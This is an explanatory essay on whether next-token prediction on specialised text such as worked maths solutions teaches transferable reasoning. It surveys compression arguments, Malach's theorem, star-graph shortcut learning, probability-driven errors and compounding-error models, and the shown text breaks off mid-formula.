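# Does next-token prediction on specialised text teach transferable reasoning?

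## What the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol. Developers train the network by next-token prediction, which means they run existing text through it and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Most of the text is general, but developers also use specialised text, such as solved mathematics problems, scientific papers and program code. They hope that if the network learns to predict such text well, it will be able to do what the people who wrote it did. Researchers disagree about whether that happens and how far the ability extends to problems that aren't in the text.

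One example is enough to see what the training consists of. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with solutions by human writers. In one of them Beth bakes four batches of cookies in a week, two dozen to a batch, and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Shortened, the solution runs:

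> 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies. 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each.

A text like this, with a problem, the steps and the answer, is a *worked solution*. The steps before the answer are a *chain of thought*.

Training turns the text into one small exercise per token. After "4 × 2 =" the target is "8", after "8 dozen" it is "cookies", and after "96 / 16 =" it is "6". At every position the network gets the true earlier tokens as input, whatever it predicted for them, so a bad prediction for the "8" does not affect the exercise after "96 / 16 =". When the model later writes a solution by itself, each token it produces becomes input for the next, so a bad prediction can affect later ones. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a solution that goes off course at that stage soon becomes unrecoverable.

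The quantity that training pushes down is the *loss*, the mean over all *T* tokens of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the network gives the three tokens "=", "6" and "cookies" near the end of the solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.223, and their mean is 0.34. If an update raises the probability of "6" to 0.9, the mean drops to 0.14. A confident mistake would raise the mean sharply, because a probability of 0.01 for the true token contributes a term of 4.6.

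Minus log *p* can also be read as a code length, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. It is the amount of information needed to tell the true token to someone who has the same model. At a probability of 0.5 this is exactly one bit, and better predictions give shorter codes.

The formula has no term for how the network arrives at its 0.9. The network might divide 96 by 16, it might have been trained on Beth's problem already, or it might have learned that answers to sharing problems tend to be small whole numbers, which would account for part of the 0.9. The formula also gives the same weight to "cookies" as to "6", although only "6" takes any arithmetic.

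### One loss at three stages

*Pretraining* from scratch starts with random parameters and produces a *base model*. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that every token carries loss, including the first, which is predicted from a special start marker. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a mix of about 6 trillion, so the network goes through the mix roughly once (some documents occur in it more than once). Researchers who want to know exactly what a model was trained on work at a smaller scale with narrower data. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters only on the moves of human chess games, and another 1-billion-parameter model on up to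 200 billion tokens, 70% of which came from a corpus of mathematical web text.

*Continued pretraining* takes a finished base model and keeps training it with the same loss on a large body of domain text. An early case is *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which used 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and research papers, with 5% general text mixed in. Mixing in general text is common. *MIND* (2024) took a model already trained on 700 billion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, 33 billion of them mathematical and 17 billion from the general web, to make the change in data less abrupt. The number of passes through the data varies a great deal, sometimes within one experiment. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares corpora by training a small model for 150 billion tokens on each, which means about 17 passes through the smallest corpus (8.9 billion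 tokens) and little more than one through the largest (120.2 billion). Normally the loss is computed on all tokens here too. *Rho-1* (2024) is an exception because it uses only 60 or 70% of tokens in the loss, which a second model helps to pick.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses far less text, in the form of problem and solution pairs. For SmolLM3, a small open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 37.5 billion for everything after pretraining and mid-training, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. The question usually serves only as context. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives response tokens a weight of 1 in the loss and prompt tokens a weight of 0, so for Beth's problem the loss would count only the tokens from "4 × 2" onward. Cobbe and colleagues, however, fine-tuned with loss on all training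 tokens.

Developers also disagree on how often to repeat the data. Cobbe's group made 20 passes over 7,500 problems. Ettinger and colleagues made only two passes over about 2.27 million examples, to avoid overfitting. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested between one and 256 passes on sets of 200 to 51,200 examples.

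Next-token training is usually compared with *reinforcement learning* (RL), which in this field mostly means training on the model's own attempts. For Beth's problem the developer needs only the answer, 6, and no worked solution. The model writes, say, eight solutions. Those that end in 6 earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, and the update makes the rewarded attempts more probable. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, and Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. Researchers call text written by the model in training *on-policy*, and text from any other source, such as a textbook or a stronger model, *off-policy*. One weakness of RL is that a check on the final answer also rewards flawed reasoning that happens to end in 6. Another is that a random network would almost never earn a reward, as Shen and colleagues note, so in practice RL comes after next-token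 training. If two models share a starting point and one continues with worked solutions and the other with rewards, comparing them can show how much the next-token objective contributes by itself.

### The terms of the dispute

*Memorisation* means solving a problem only because that problem, or its solution, was in the training data. Suppose a model answers 6 for Beth, and still answers 6 when she bakes six batches instead of four. The right answer is now 9, so memorisation is the likely explanation. Some researchers, including Kopiczko and colleagues, use the word more loosely, for a model's ability to reproduce its training text token by token. Their models improved on separate test problems as they approached full reproduction, so memorisation in this looser sense does not imply memorisation in the strict sense.

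*Contamination* is the presence of test problems, or their equivalents, in the training data. For example, Beth's problem might be in a test while the pretraining text includes a copy from a homework forum. Ettinger and colleagues checked their fine-tuning and RL data for copies by comparing runs of eight tokens, and removed matches where at least half of the runs in a test item appeared in a training item. A problem about Omar, who fills four trays with two dozen rolls each for 16 guests, could easily pass such a filter. It would still be a *semantic duplicate* of Beth's problem, because learning to solve it is enough to solve hers.

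*Overfitting* is improvement on the training text with no improvement, or a decline, on unseen text or tasks. For example, the probability of Beth's solution keeps rising while that of a correct solution to a new problem falls. A claim of overfitting has to specify the measure, because different measures can give different results. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for a hundred passes, the loss on test problems soon got worse and the share of test problems solved at least once in a hundred attempts fell, but the share solved on a single attempt kept rising.

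A *distribution shift* is a difference between the problems a model trained on and those in the test. GSM8K solutions take two to eight steps, so a version of Beth's problem that needed twenty would be a shift, and so would one with a paragraph of irrelevant detail about her oven. *Near transfer* is improvement on unseen problems in the same domain. For example, training on Beth's problem and others like it might help with another GSM8K problem about a farmer's revenue from selling milk. *Far transfer* is improvement in other domains, such as on a logic puzzle with no numbers.

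*Forgetting* is the opposite effect, in which the model loses earlier abilities during training on new data. After training on enough sharing problems, it might answer a request to summarise a letter with a number. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, found that models whose training ended on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples could stop understanding other instructions. The researchers mixed in ordinary conversations to prevent this. Narrow text can also do damage in continued pretraining. *MathPile* (2023) reports that Mistral-7B, an open base model, got worse after continued pretraining on synthetic problem sets alone, and attributes this to the monotony of the problems.

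The remaining two terms, *acquisition* and *elicitation*, cause most of the trouble. In acquisition, training gives a model an ability it lacked, while in elicitation it brings out one the model already had. Suppose a base model, given Beth's problem, usually continues with another word problem, as a worksheet would, but solves it in 3 attempts out of 100. If a little fine-tuning raises that to 80, elicitation is the natural reading. If the model failed in all of ten thousand attempts before training and succeeds in most attempts afterwards, it has acquired something.

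"Already had" needs a practical definition, because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so strictly it could always have produced the solution. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose *accessible support*, the set of behaviours that a model can produce within a finite budget of attempts and computation. Training that makes behaviours in this set more frequent is elicitation. Training that enlarges the set is acquisition, which they call capability creation. In their view, neither SFT nor RL is inherently one or the other. Fine-tuning on solutions from a much stronger source may add behaviours that the model would never have produced, and RL may only amplify behaviours that it could already produce.

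A rise in the score doesn't show whether training taught the model a new ability or brought out one it already had. Donoway and colleagues observe that a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score, and that both can improve with more data. They suggest counting bits instead. Their method goes through the training answers in order and adds up the code length of each one just before the model trains on it, then subtracts the code length of an equal number of fresh answers under the finished model. If 100 answers take 180 bits the first time and the finished model needs half a bit for each new one, training has put 130 bits of usable structure into the parameters. Teaching an ability should take more bits than bringing one out. Some of the early gain may be neither, since a model can improve quickly just by learning the required answer format.

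### What "having the skill" could mean

The least demanding reading of "transferable reasoning" is that the model correctly answers unseen problems of the same kind as those it trained on. An ordinary benchmark score measures this, provided the test problems were not in its training data.

A stricter standard would require correct answers when the method has to change. For example, Beth now wants each of the 16 people to have nine cookies and needs to know how many batches to bake. The quantities are related in the same way as before, but the solver has to work backwards: 9 × 16 = 144 cookies, 144 / 12 = 12 dozen, 12 / 2 = 6 batches.

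Transfer could also mean using the same steps in another subject. Suppose an engineer has four tanks of water, each holding two cubic metres, and must ration the water over 16 days. The total is 8 cubic metres, which is 8,000 litres, or 500 litres a day. The plan is the same as in Beth's baking problem: find the total, convert the unit, divide. More loosely, people mean the habit of working out intermediate results before drawing a conclusion, which would be as useful in a logic puzzle or a biology question as in arithmetic.

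A model can meet one of these standards and fail the next, so the question has no single yes-or-no answer. A network that had learned only to multiply the quantities, convert dozens to units and divide by the number of people would solve Beth's original problem and any number of unseen sharing problems. But if asked how many batches would give everyone nine cookies, it would multiply 9 by 2 by 12, divide by 16 and wrongly answer 13.5. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks resemble this one.

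Real models have already shown a gap between progress on unseen problems and progress in other subjects. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on general conversations and another on similar conversations plus an equal number of short mathematical solutions. Adding the mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems, from 40.7 to 72.4. The score fell from 37.0 to 34.9 on LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning in words, and from 30.0 to 27.9 on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Across eight tests of general reasoning, six scores fell and two rose. Most of the drops were only one to three points, so they are weak evidence that the mathematics did harm. But with short solutions, a gain of more than thirty points on word problems came with almost no improvement on the other tests. The same researchers report a different pattern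 for long solutions in which the model checks its own work.

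## The view that good prediction requires the skill

Some researchers think that predicting text well enough requires understanding what produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in March 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*. He said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. He agreed that a model learns statistics, but argued that it can't compress the statistics of human writing without learning about their causes, which include people's thoughts, feelings and ideas.

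In a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same month, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel in which the next word, on the last page, is the culprit's name. To predict it well, a model has to have followed the clues. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives a similar example from chess, where thinking several moves ahead helps to predict the next one. Sutskever also thought that prediction could make a model more capable than the people it learned from, because a good enough network might be able to extrapolate from ordinary people's writing how someone of far greater ability would act.

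Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "3233, 53, 61" only had to multiply 53 by 61, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 3233 to predict the rest of the line. Similarly, people make mistakes without trying, but a model has to know a writer well enough to predict the particular mistake. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models won't factor large numbers. He was responding to the claim that a model trained on human text can't learn to do anything that humans can't, and he argues that better prediction continues to lower the loss beyond human ability.

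Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted this but disputed other parts of the essay. Yudkowsky had called it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human. One commenter replied that human brains also predict their sensory input, that doing so perfectly would be just as hard, and that the comparison means little until someone specifies how well each task has to be done. Another saw no reason to think that networks of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, would ever come close to perfect prediction. The second objection is more serious for the present question, because a network may never learn to factor numbers even if doing so would lower its loss.

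A later restatement, Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares next-token training with predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns a model of the world by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If the theory is right, "it only predicts" is a poor argument that a network lacks understanding. But the analogy can't show that any particular network has learned such a model.

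### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's word "compress" has an exact meaning. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* how any next-token predictor can shrink a file without losing information, using a method called arithmetic coding. A program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the true token, then divides that part again for the next token. For the three tokens near the end of Beth's solution, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the final interval has a width of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The program sends a binary number that identifies this interval, and a receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the tokens.

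Narrower intervals take more digits to specify. The file's length is the sum of the three tokens' code lengths, about 1.47 bits, plus less than two bits of rounding for the whole message. In *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms, the same sum is 1.02, which is the total of the three losses, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

This holds however the predictor gets its probabilities. Delétang and colleagues also applied the equivalence in reverse, generating images with gzip, a common file compressor that looks for repeated strings. The images were much noisier than those from a language model. The researchers also caution that a good compression rate doesn't strictly guarantee good output when a model generates by itself, because small errors accumulate.

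Their main experiment gives the view some support. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mostly on text, compressed grey-scale image patches to 48.0% of their size and recorded speech to 21.0%, according to the table of results (the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). PNG, a format made for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, made for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Something the model learned from text evidently helped with other data, and the researchers attribute this to its ability to adapt to whatever it is reading. But the figures leave out the model, which takes up 140 times as much space as the gigabyte of data. A network of 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% but made the image data more than twice as large. Since this network was far smaller than Chinchilla and trained on narrower text, the comparison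 can't show whether size or training data caused the difference.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Lowering the loss on a text is the same as finding a shorter code for it. This is a theorem.
2. The average loss over everything that a source might produce is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. This is also a theorem.
3. For some tokens, a system can get the probabilities right only by carrying out the calculation behind the text, or an equivalent one. In special cases this is provable. No finite table holds the products of all whole numbers, for example, so a perfect predictor of products would need a method. For human writing in general, the premise is an empirical claim.
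4. Real training on real text comes close enough to the true probabilities for networks to acquire such calculations. This is empirical.
5. Networks can then use what they acquired on problems unlike those in the text, and even surpass the writers. The first half is empirical and the second, so far as it rests on this argument, is a hope.

The first two premises don't account for limits on computing power. An observer with unlimited computing power who is given 3233 learns nothing new from being told that it is 53 times 61. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) objects that classical information theory assumes observers of this kind, and proposes epiplexity as a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. The output of a pseudorandom number generator has a short exact description, but it is noise to such a learner. So even if a text has a simple cause,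 a real network may be unable to find it.

On the fourth premise, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) makes the strong claim that ability rises linearly with compression. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) warns that the loss can be a poor predictor of performance on later tasks. It proposes looking at *coverage*, the probability that a model gives to good answers. Without enough coverage, neither further training nor choosing the best of many attempts can succeed. The paper's theory still favours next-token prediction, because it implies that this training improves coverage and that coverage generalises faster than the loss. But a model with good coverage may still need repeated attempts to reach a good answer, so coverage doesn't show that the model can produce one reliably.

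Sutskever has become more cautious about the fifth premise. In Patel's second interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a student who practised for 100 hours. This comparison was mainly about RL on narrow tasks. He still described pretraining text as the world as people project it onto text, so he seems to have kept his view of what there is to learn from it.

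### How far shortcuts go: 17 × 24

Suppose a text contains "17 × 24 =" and the model has to predict the answer, 408, which for simplicity counts as one token. If the model can predict only that the answer has three digits, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over the 900 three-digit numbers, for a loss of ln 900, about 6.8 nats. If it multiplies correctly, the loss is about 0.

A model can improve its prediction with simpler methods than multiplying 17 by 24. Rounding puts the answer near 400, say between 350 and 450, and the last digit has to be 8 because 7 × 4 = 28. Ten numbers meet both conditions, from 358 to 448, and spreading probability evenly over them gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The model has then cut its loss by 4.5 of the possible 6.8 nats, or two thirds, but if it has to give one answer, it will be right one time in ten.

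To remove the last 2.3 nats, the model has to distinguish 408 from the other nine candidates. In the limit of perfect prediction, it can do this for every pair of numbers, however long, so it must have a method equivalent to multiplication. The argument proves less for two-digit numbers alone, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs and a large network could store the products. Ten-digit numbers form about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, too many to store in any table.

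A loss above zero doesn't determine which method a model uses. A model that narrows every product down to ten candidates and guesses among them has an average loss of 2.3 nats and gets 10% of its answers right. A model that multiplies correctly on 66% of the problems and guesses blindly among 900 numbers on the rest has the same average loss.

In general text, the difference barely affects the mean loss. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication, the extra 2.3 nats on that token add 0.000023 to the mean. In a collection of solved arithmetic where one token in 20 is such an answer, they add 0.115. This is a reason to expect more from specialised text, since the skill accounts for more of the remaining loss.

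Real networks can get stuck partway through learning a skill. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines transformers, the standard type of network for language models, during fine-tuning on eight-digit products. The models quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third. Loss on the four remaining digits stopped falling, and the models never learned them. A larger network did no better. With a second training target, the model learned the middle digits too, so the network could represent the solution, but ordinary training didn't find it. Networks sometimes leave such a plateau after much longer training, as in the phenomenon called grokking, but the argument doesn't guarantee that they will.

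### Malach's theorem

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that for every function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset on which next-token training produces a good approximation of that function. This holds even for a linear predictor, which scores each possible next token by a weighted sum over the earlier tokens and picks the token with the highest score.

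A linear predictor can't directly compute even "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but it can if the text includes intermediate steps. Suppose each line gives the two bits, then a 1 if at least one of them is 1, then a 1 if both are, and then the answer, with 0 used otherwise. For the bits 1 and 0 the line is 1 0 1 0 1, and for 1 and 1 it is 1 1 1 1 0. The third token is 1 when the first two add up to at least 1, the fourth is 1 when they add up to at least 2, and the fifth is 1 when the third minus the fourth is at least 1. Each step is a weighted sum with a threshold, which a linear predictor can learn. Malach's proof extends this to whole circuits, with one token for each elementary operation, and every efficient program has a circuit of manageable size.

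Training then has to solve many easy problems instead of one hard one, but each step must be very reliable. For a 100-step chain to go wrong at most 1% of the time, Malach's bound requires an error rate of at most 0.01% per step.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the text includes every intermediate step, without errors, in a form that lets a simple rule produce each token from the earlier ones. In the proof, the dataset comes from a predictor that already simulates the program for the target function. Human worked solutions leave out steps, contain mistakes, and often don't explain why the writer chose a method. Malach acknowledges that the complexity of learning did not "disappear", and that data with all the steps might be costly or impossible to get. The guarantee also covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs.

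His example of *parity* illustrates how much the intermediate steps contribute. The task is to say whether the number of ones among a hidden selection of *n* bits is odd. If the text gives only the bits and the answer, variants of gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, need on the order of 2ⁿ training steps, or about a billion for 30 bits. If the text also includes intermediate tokens, even a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently, with the number of those tokens growing only as the logarithm of *n*.

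*Position* (2025) derives the theorem by another route and also states it as "there exists a dataset". Nobody has shown that web pages or collections of worked solutions are datasets of the required kind. If they aren't, a network may lower its loss with shortcuts like those for 17 × 24. *Position* conjectures that chains of thought help real models by splitting a hard problem into small ones that each depend on few inputs.

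Malach also trained a simple network of 775 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers, using three quarters of all such pairs, with long multiplication written out in full. The network had no attention mechanism, which transformers use to relate distant tokens. On 1,000 of the remaining pairs, it got 96.9% of the products exactly right, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had scored 5.3% in other researchers' tests. Malach made the task easier by giving pairs of digits their own tokens and padding numbers to equal length. Even so, a transformer of 70 million parameters, trained on the same kind of text, got only 72% of the individual digits right, though he thinks a bigger one might do better.

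All of his test numbers had four digits, like those in training. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that standard transformers fail almost completely on numbers longer than those they trained on, and that adding parameters doesn't help. The multiplication method taught in primary school needs only two digits and a carry at each step, however long the numbers are.

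## The view that the objective rewards cheaper substitutes

Next-token prediction rewards anything that lowers the loss. Its critics think that in much text, something simpler than the writer's skill lowers the loss nearly as far. For example, a model that narrows the answer to 17 × 24 down to ten candidates has removed two thirds of its loss without multiplying. The critics disagree about what the substitute is: copying from the visible part of the answer, a preference for common text, or a stock of remembered fragments. Yann LeCun's objection differs because it would apply even to a model that had learned the skill almost perfectly.

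### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task that is easy to solve but that ordinary next-token training fails to teach. A star graph has a centre and several separate paths leading away from it. This one has two:

```
      7 → 4 → 9 → 1
    ↗
  3
    ↘
      5 → 8 → 6 → 2
```

The model gets a graph's edges in random order (8→6, 3→7, 9→1 and so on), with 3 as the start and 2 as the goal. It has to write the path 3, 5, 8, 6, 2. The numbers change from graph to graph, so remembering old paths doesn't help. The easy method is to work back from the goal. The only edge into 2 comes from 6, the only edge into 6 comes from 8, and one more step back leads to 5, which is next to the start.

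During training, however, the network sees the correct earlier nodes. To predict the 8, it only needs to look up the edge that starts at 5, and it can predict the 6 and the 2 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat doesn't work for the 5, because two edges leave the start. A network that guesses there has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that node and almost none on the other three. On average it predicts seven nodes in eight correctly, but half of its paths are wrong.

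The model could have learned the backward method one step at a time from the later nodes, but the cheat has already brought their loss close to zero. That leaves the first node, which the model predicts correctly only if every backward step is right. If each of three steps has ten candidate operations, only one of the 1,000 combinations improves the prediction, and the nearly correct ones give gradient descent no signal. More data doesn't help, because the cheat works on any number of graphs.

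The experiments match this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks of two architectures, including a pretrained GPT-2, on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training answers. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks found the right path 48 to 50% of the time with two branches, 19 to 20% with five and 8 to 10% with ten, about the same as guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it was the right one.

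Two changes helped. The first was to write the path backwards, as 2, 6, 8, 5, 3. Every network then scored above 96% with up to ten branches, although the objective was still next-token prediction. The second, *teacherless* training, replaces the visible answer with dummy tokens, so the network has to predict all the nodes from the graph alone. With this method, GPT-2 scored at least 97% on five-node paths with up to ten branches but zero on twenty-node paths, and the smaller networks mostly learned nothing. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also found that teacherless training didn't work consistently.

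Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, replies that the failure depends on details of the task. He confirmed that ordinary training fails on the original version even with graphs of nine nodes, then made the task learnable with small changes, such as hiding or randomly replacing some of the earlier answer nodes during training. If the 5 and the 8 are hidden, the network can find the 6 only by stepping back from the 2, which is also the first part of finding the 5. He thinks the original task gives the network too much help, which leaves it no smaller problems to learn from. His fixes work less well as graphs grow, but he considers this irrelevant because he is disputing the claim that standard training can't learn the task at all.

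Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later changed the objective instead. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, they trained networks to predict several upcoming tokens at each position, but still had them generate one token at a time. Predicting just one extra token raised accuracy on two-branch graphs to 100%, compared with 50% for next-token training. They also tried binary trees, where every step is a choice and the cheat is useless. Networks trained on next-token prediction did begin to learn this task, but in most settings they still did worse than those trained on multi-token prediction. On 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical clauses, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, it raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

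Training a model to predict more tokens doesn't reliably fix the problem. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a network trained to predict four tokens at once failed on graphs with five branches, while one trained to predict the order in which upcoming tokens appear solved them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that extra token targets made next-token prediction worse. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing tokens in any order, reached about 100% accuracy on graphs with five branches, while the next-token baseline stayed at 20%.

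All of this concerns a task that its inventors designed to expose a weakness. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls it a textbook adversarial example. Networks trained on ordinary text look ahead to some extent. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports that researchers could predict two or three tokens ahead from the middle layers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Bachmann and Nagarajan themselves say the failure may not extend to ordinary text, though they suspect it affects stories, where the author plans the twist before writing the opening.

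A proof may open with a substitution that the author found by working back from the result. The lines after it are routine, and a network could learn to predict them well without learning how to find the substitution. If this conjecture is right, next-token prediction is likely to teach least about finding such substitutions.

### Probable text in place of the answer

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what a system trained to predict internet text should be good and bad at. They expected it to do better when a task is common in such text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

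One of their tests was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted by 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Counting back 12 letters is no harder than counting back 13, but the 13-letter cipher is over 100 times as common on the internet. GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a likely sequence of words, decoding 51% of those messages correctly but only 13% of those with unlikely answers. In another test, reversing a sequence of words, it scored 97% when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was unlikely.

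The same pattern appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

A rough calculation shows how a good predictor can make such errors. Suppose its imperfect decoding favours the right word over a rival by 5 to 1, but the rival is 20 times as common after the preceding words. The combined odds are then 4 to 1 for the rival. Weighing evidence this way lowers the loss on ordinary text, which often contains misprints, but on a cipher it produces fluent English that has little to do with the message. Exact decoding would rule out the rival, so the errors depend on incomplete decoding skill as well as a preference for common text.

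GPT-4 had evidently learned part of the procedure, because it decoded 13% of the unlikely messages, and a model that only guessed likely English would have decoded almost none. GPT-4's advantage on common tasks may also come more from the training data than from the objective, since most learners do better at what they have practised more.

McCoy and several colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason with reinforcement learning. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate on probable tasks and answers, and it used fewer reasoning tokens for them.

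### Matching remembered fragments

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue that models solve multi-step problems largely by matching parts of the calculation to parts they saw in training. For example, the first step in multiplying 7 × 49 is 7 × 9 = 63, which gives a 3 and a carried 6. The second is 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which makes the answer 343. Multiplying 7 × 149 begins with the same two steps, so a network that trained on the smaller problem has already seen most of the working for the larger one.

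In their best-known results, from early 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems right and ChatGPT got 55%. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Including the written steps in the training text didn't fix this, and neither did training for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000.

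Two observations support the matching account. The partial calculations behind a test problem had appeared in training much more often when the model got the problem right than when it got it wrong. A model trained on written steps was also tested on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size that was not in its training set. Of its correct answers, 82.3% had at least one mistake in the working, so the written steps can't fully explain the answers.

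Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on planning, calls the general idea *approximate retrieval*. On this view, a model reconstructs something close to what it has seen, rather than looking up an exact record as a database would, and the result can pass for reasoning. If so, models should struggle when they have to combine familiar pieces in unfamiliar ways. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) describes such a case, in which next-token models reliably reproduce paths from their training data but do much worse when they have to join segments of several paths.

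Evidence of matching doesn't rule out a general method. A person doing long multiplication also combines remembered one-digit products, and the method is general if it works for numbers the person hasn't seen. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't inspect the models' activations and could only establish a correlation. The layout of the text may also matter, since Malach's much smaller network did well on unseen products after training on uniformly formatted steps.

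The 59% figure no longer describes what language models can do. Current reasoning models can write out the partial products or run a line of code, so three-digit multiplication is no longer a serious test of them. The finding that models fail on numbers longer than those in training has held up better. More direct ways to test for retrieval are to search the training data for the problems themselves, or to change the problems and see whether accuracy drops.

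### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, objects that errors accumulate as these models write token by token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) states his argument as a formula: if each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, all *n* tokens are right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a 200-token answer has about a 13% chance of being entirely right. Reducing the rate to 0.1% raises that chance to about 82%, but for a 2,000-token answer it falls to about 14%.

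The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent and that none can be corrected. But many tokens, like "cookies" after "96" in Beth's solution, carry almost no risk of error. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a small network the correct first node on the star graph and let it write the rest, accuracy barely fell even on paths of 40 nodes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that an error spreads according to how strongly later tokens depend on it, so a mistake in code may stay local while an early mistake in a poem can spoil the whole poem.

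Dependence between errors can also make reasoning less reliable. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which mistakes left in the text make later mistakes more likely, and the error rate grows by a constant factor per step. If the rate starts at 1% and the factor is 1.01, it reaches about 7% by step 200. The sketch is qualitative, and nobody has fitted these values to data.

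Correction changes the result most. Dziri and colleagues include it in one of their proofs, which supports LeCun's conclusion only if correction is rare. Let ε be the probability that a correct calculation goes wrong at the next step, and *c* the probability that a wrong one gets back on track. The probability *s* of being right after *n* steps is then

$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

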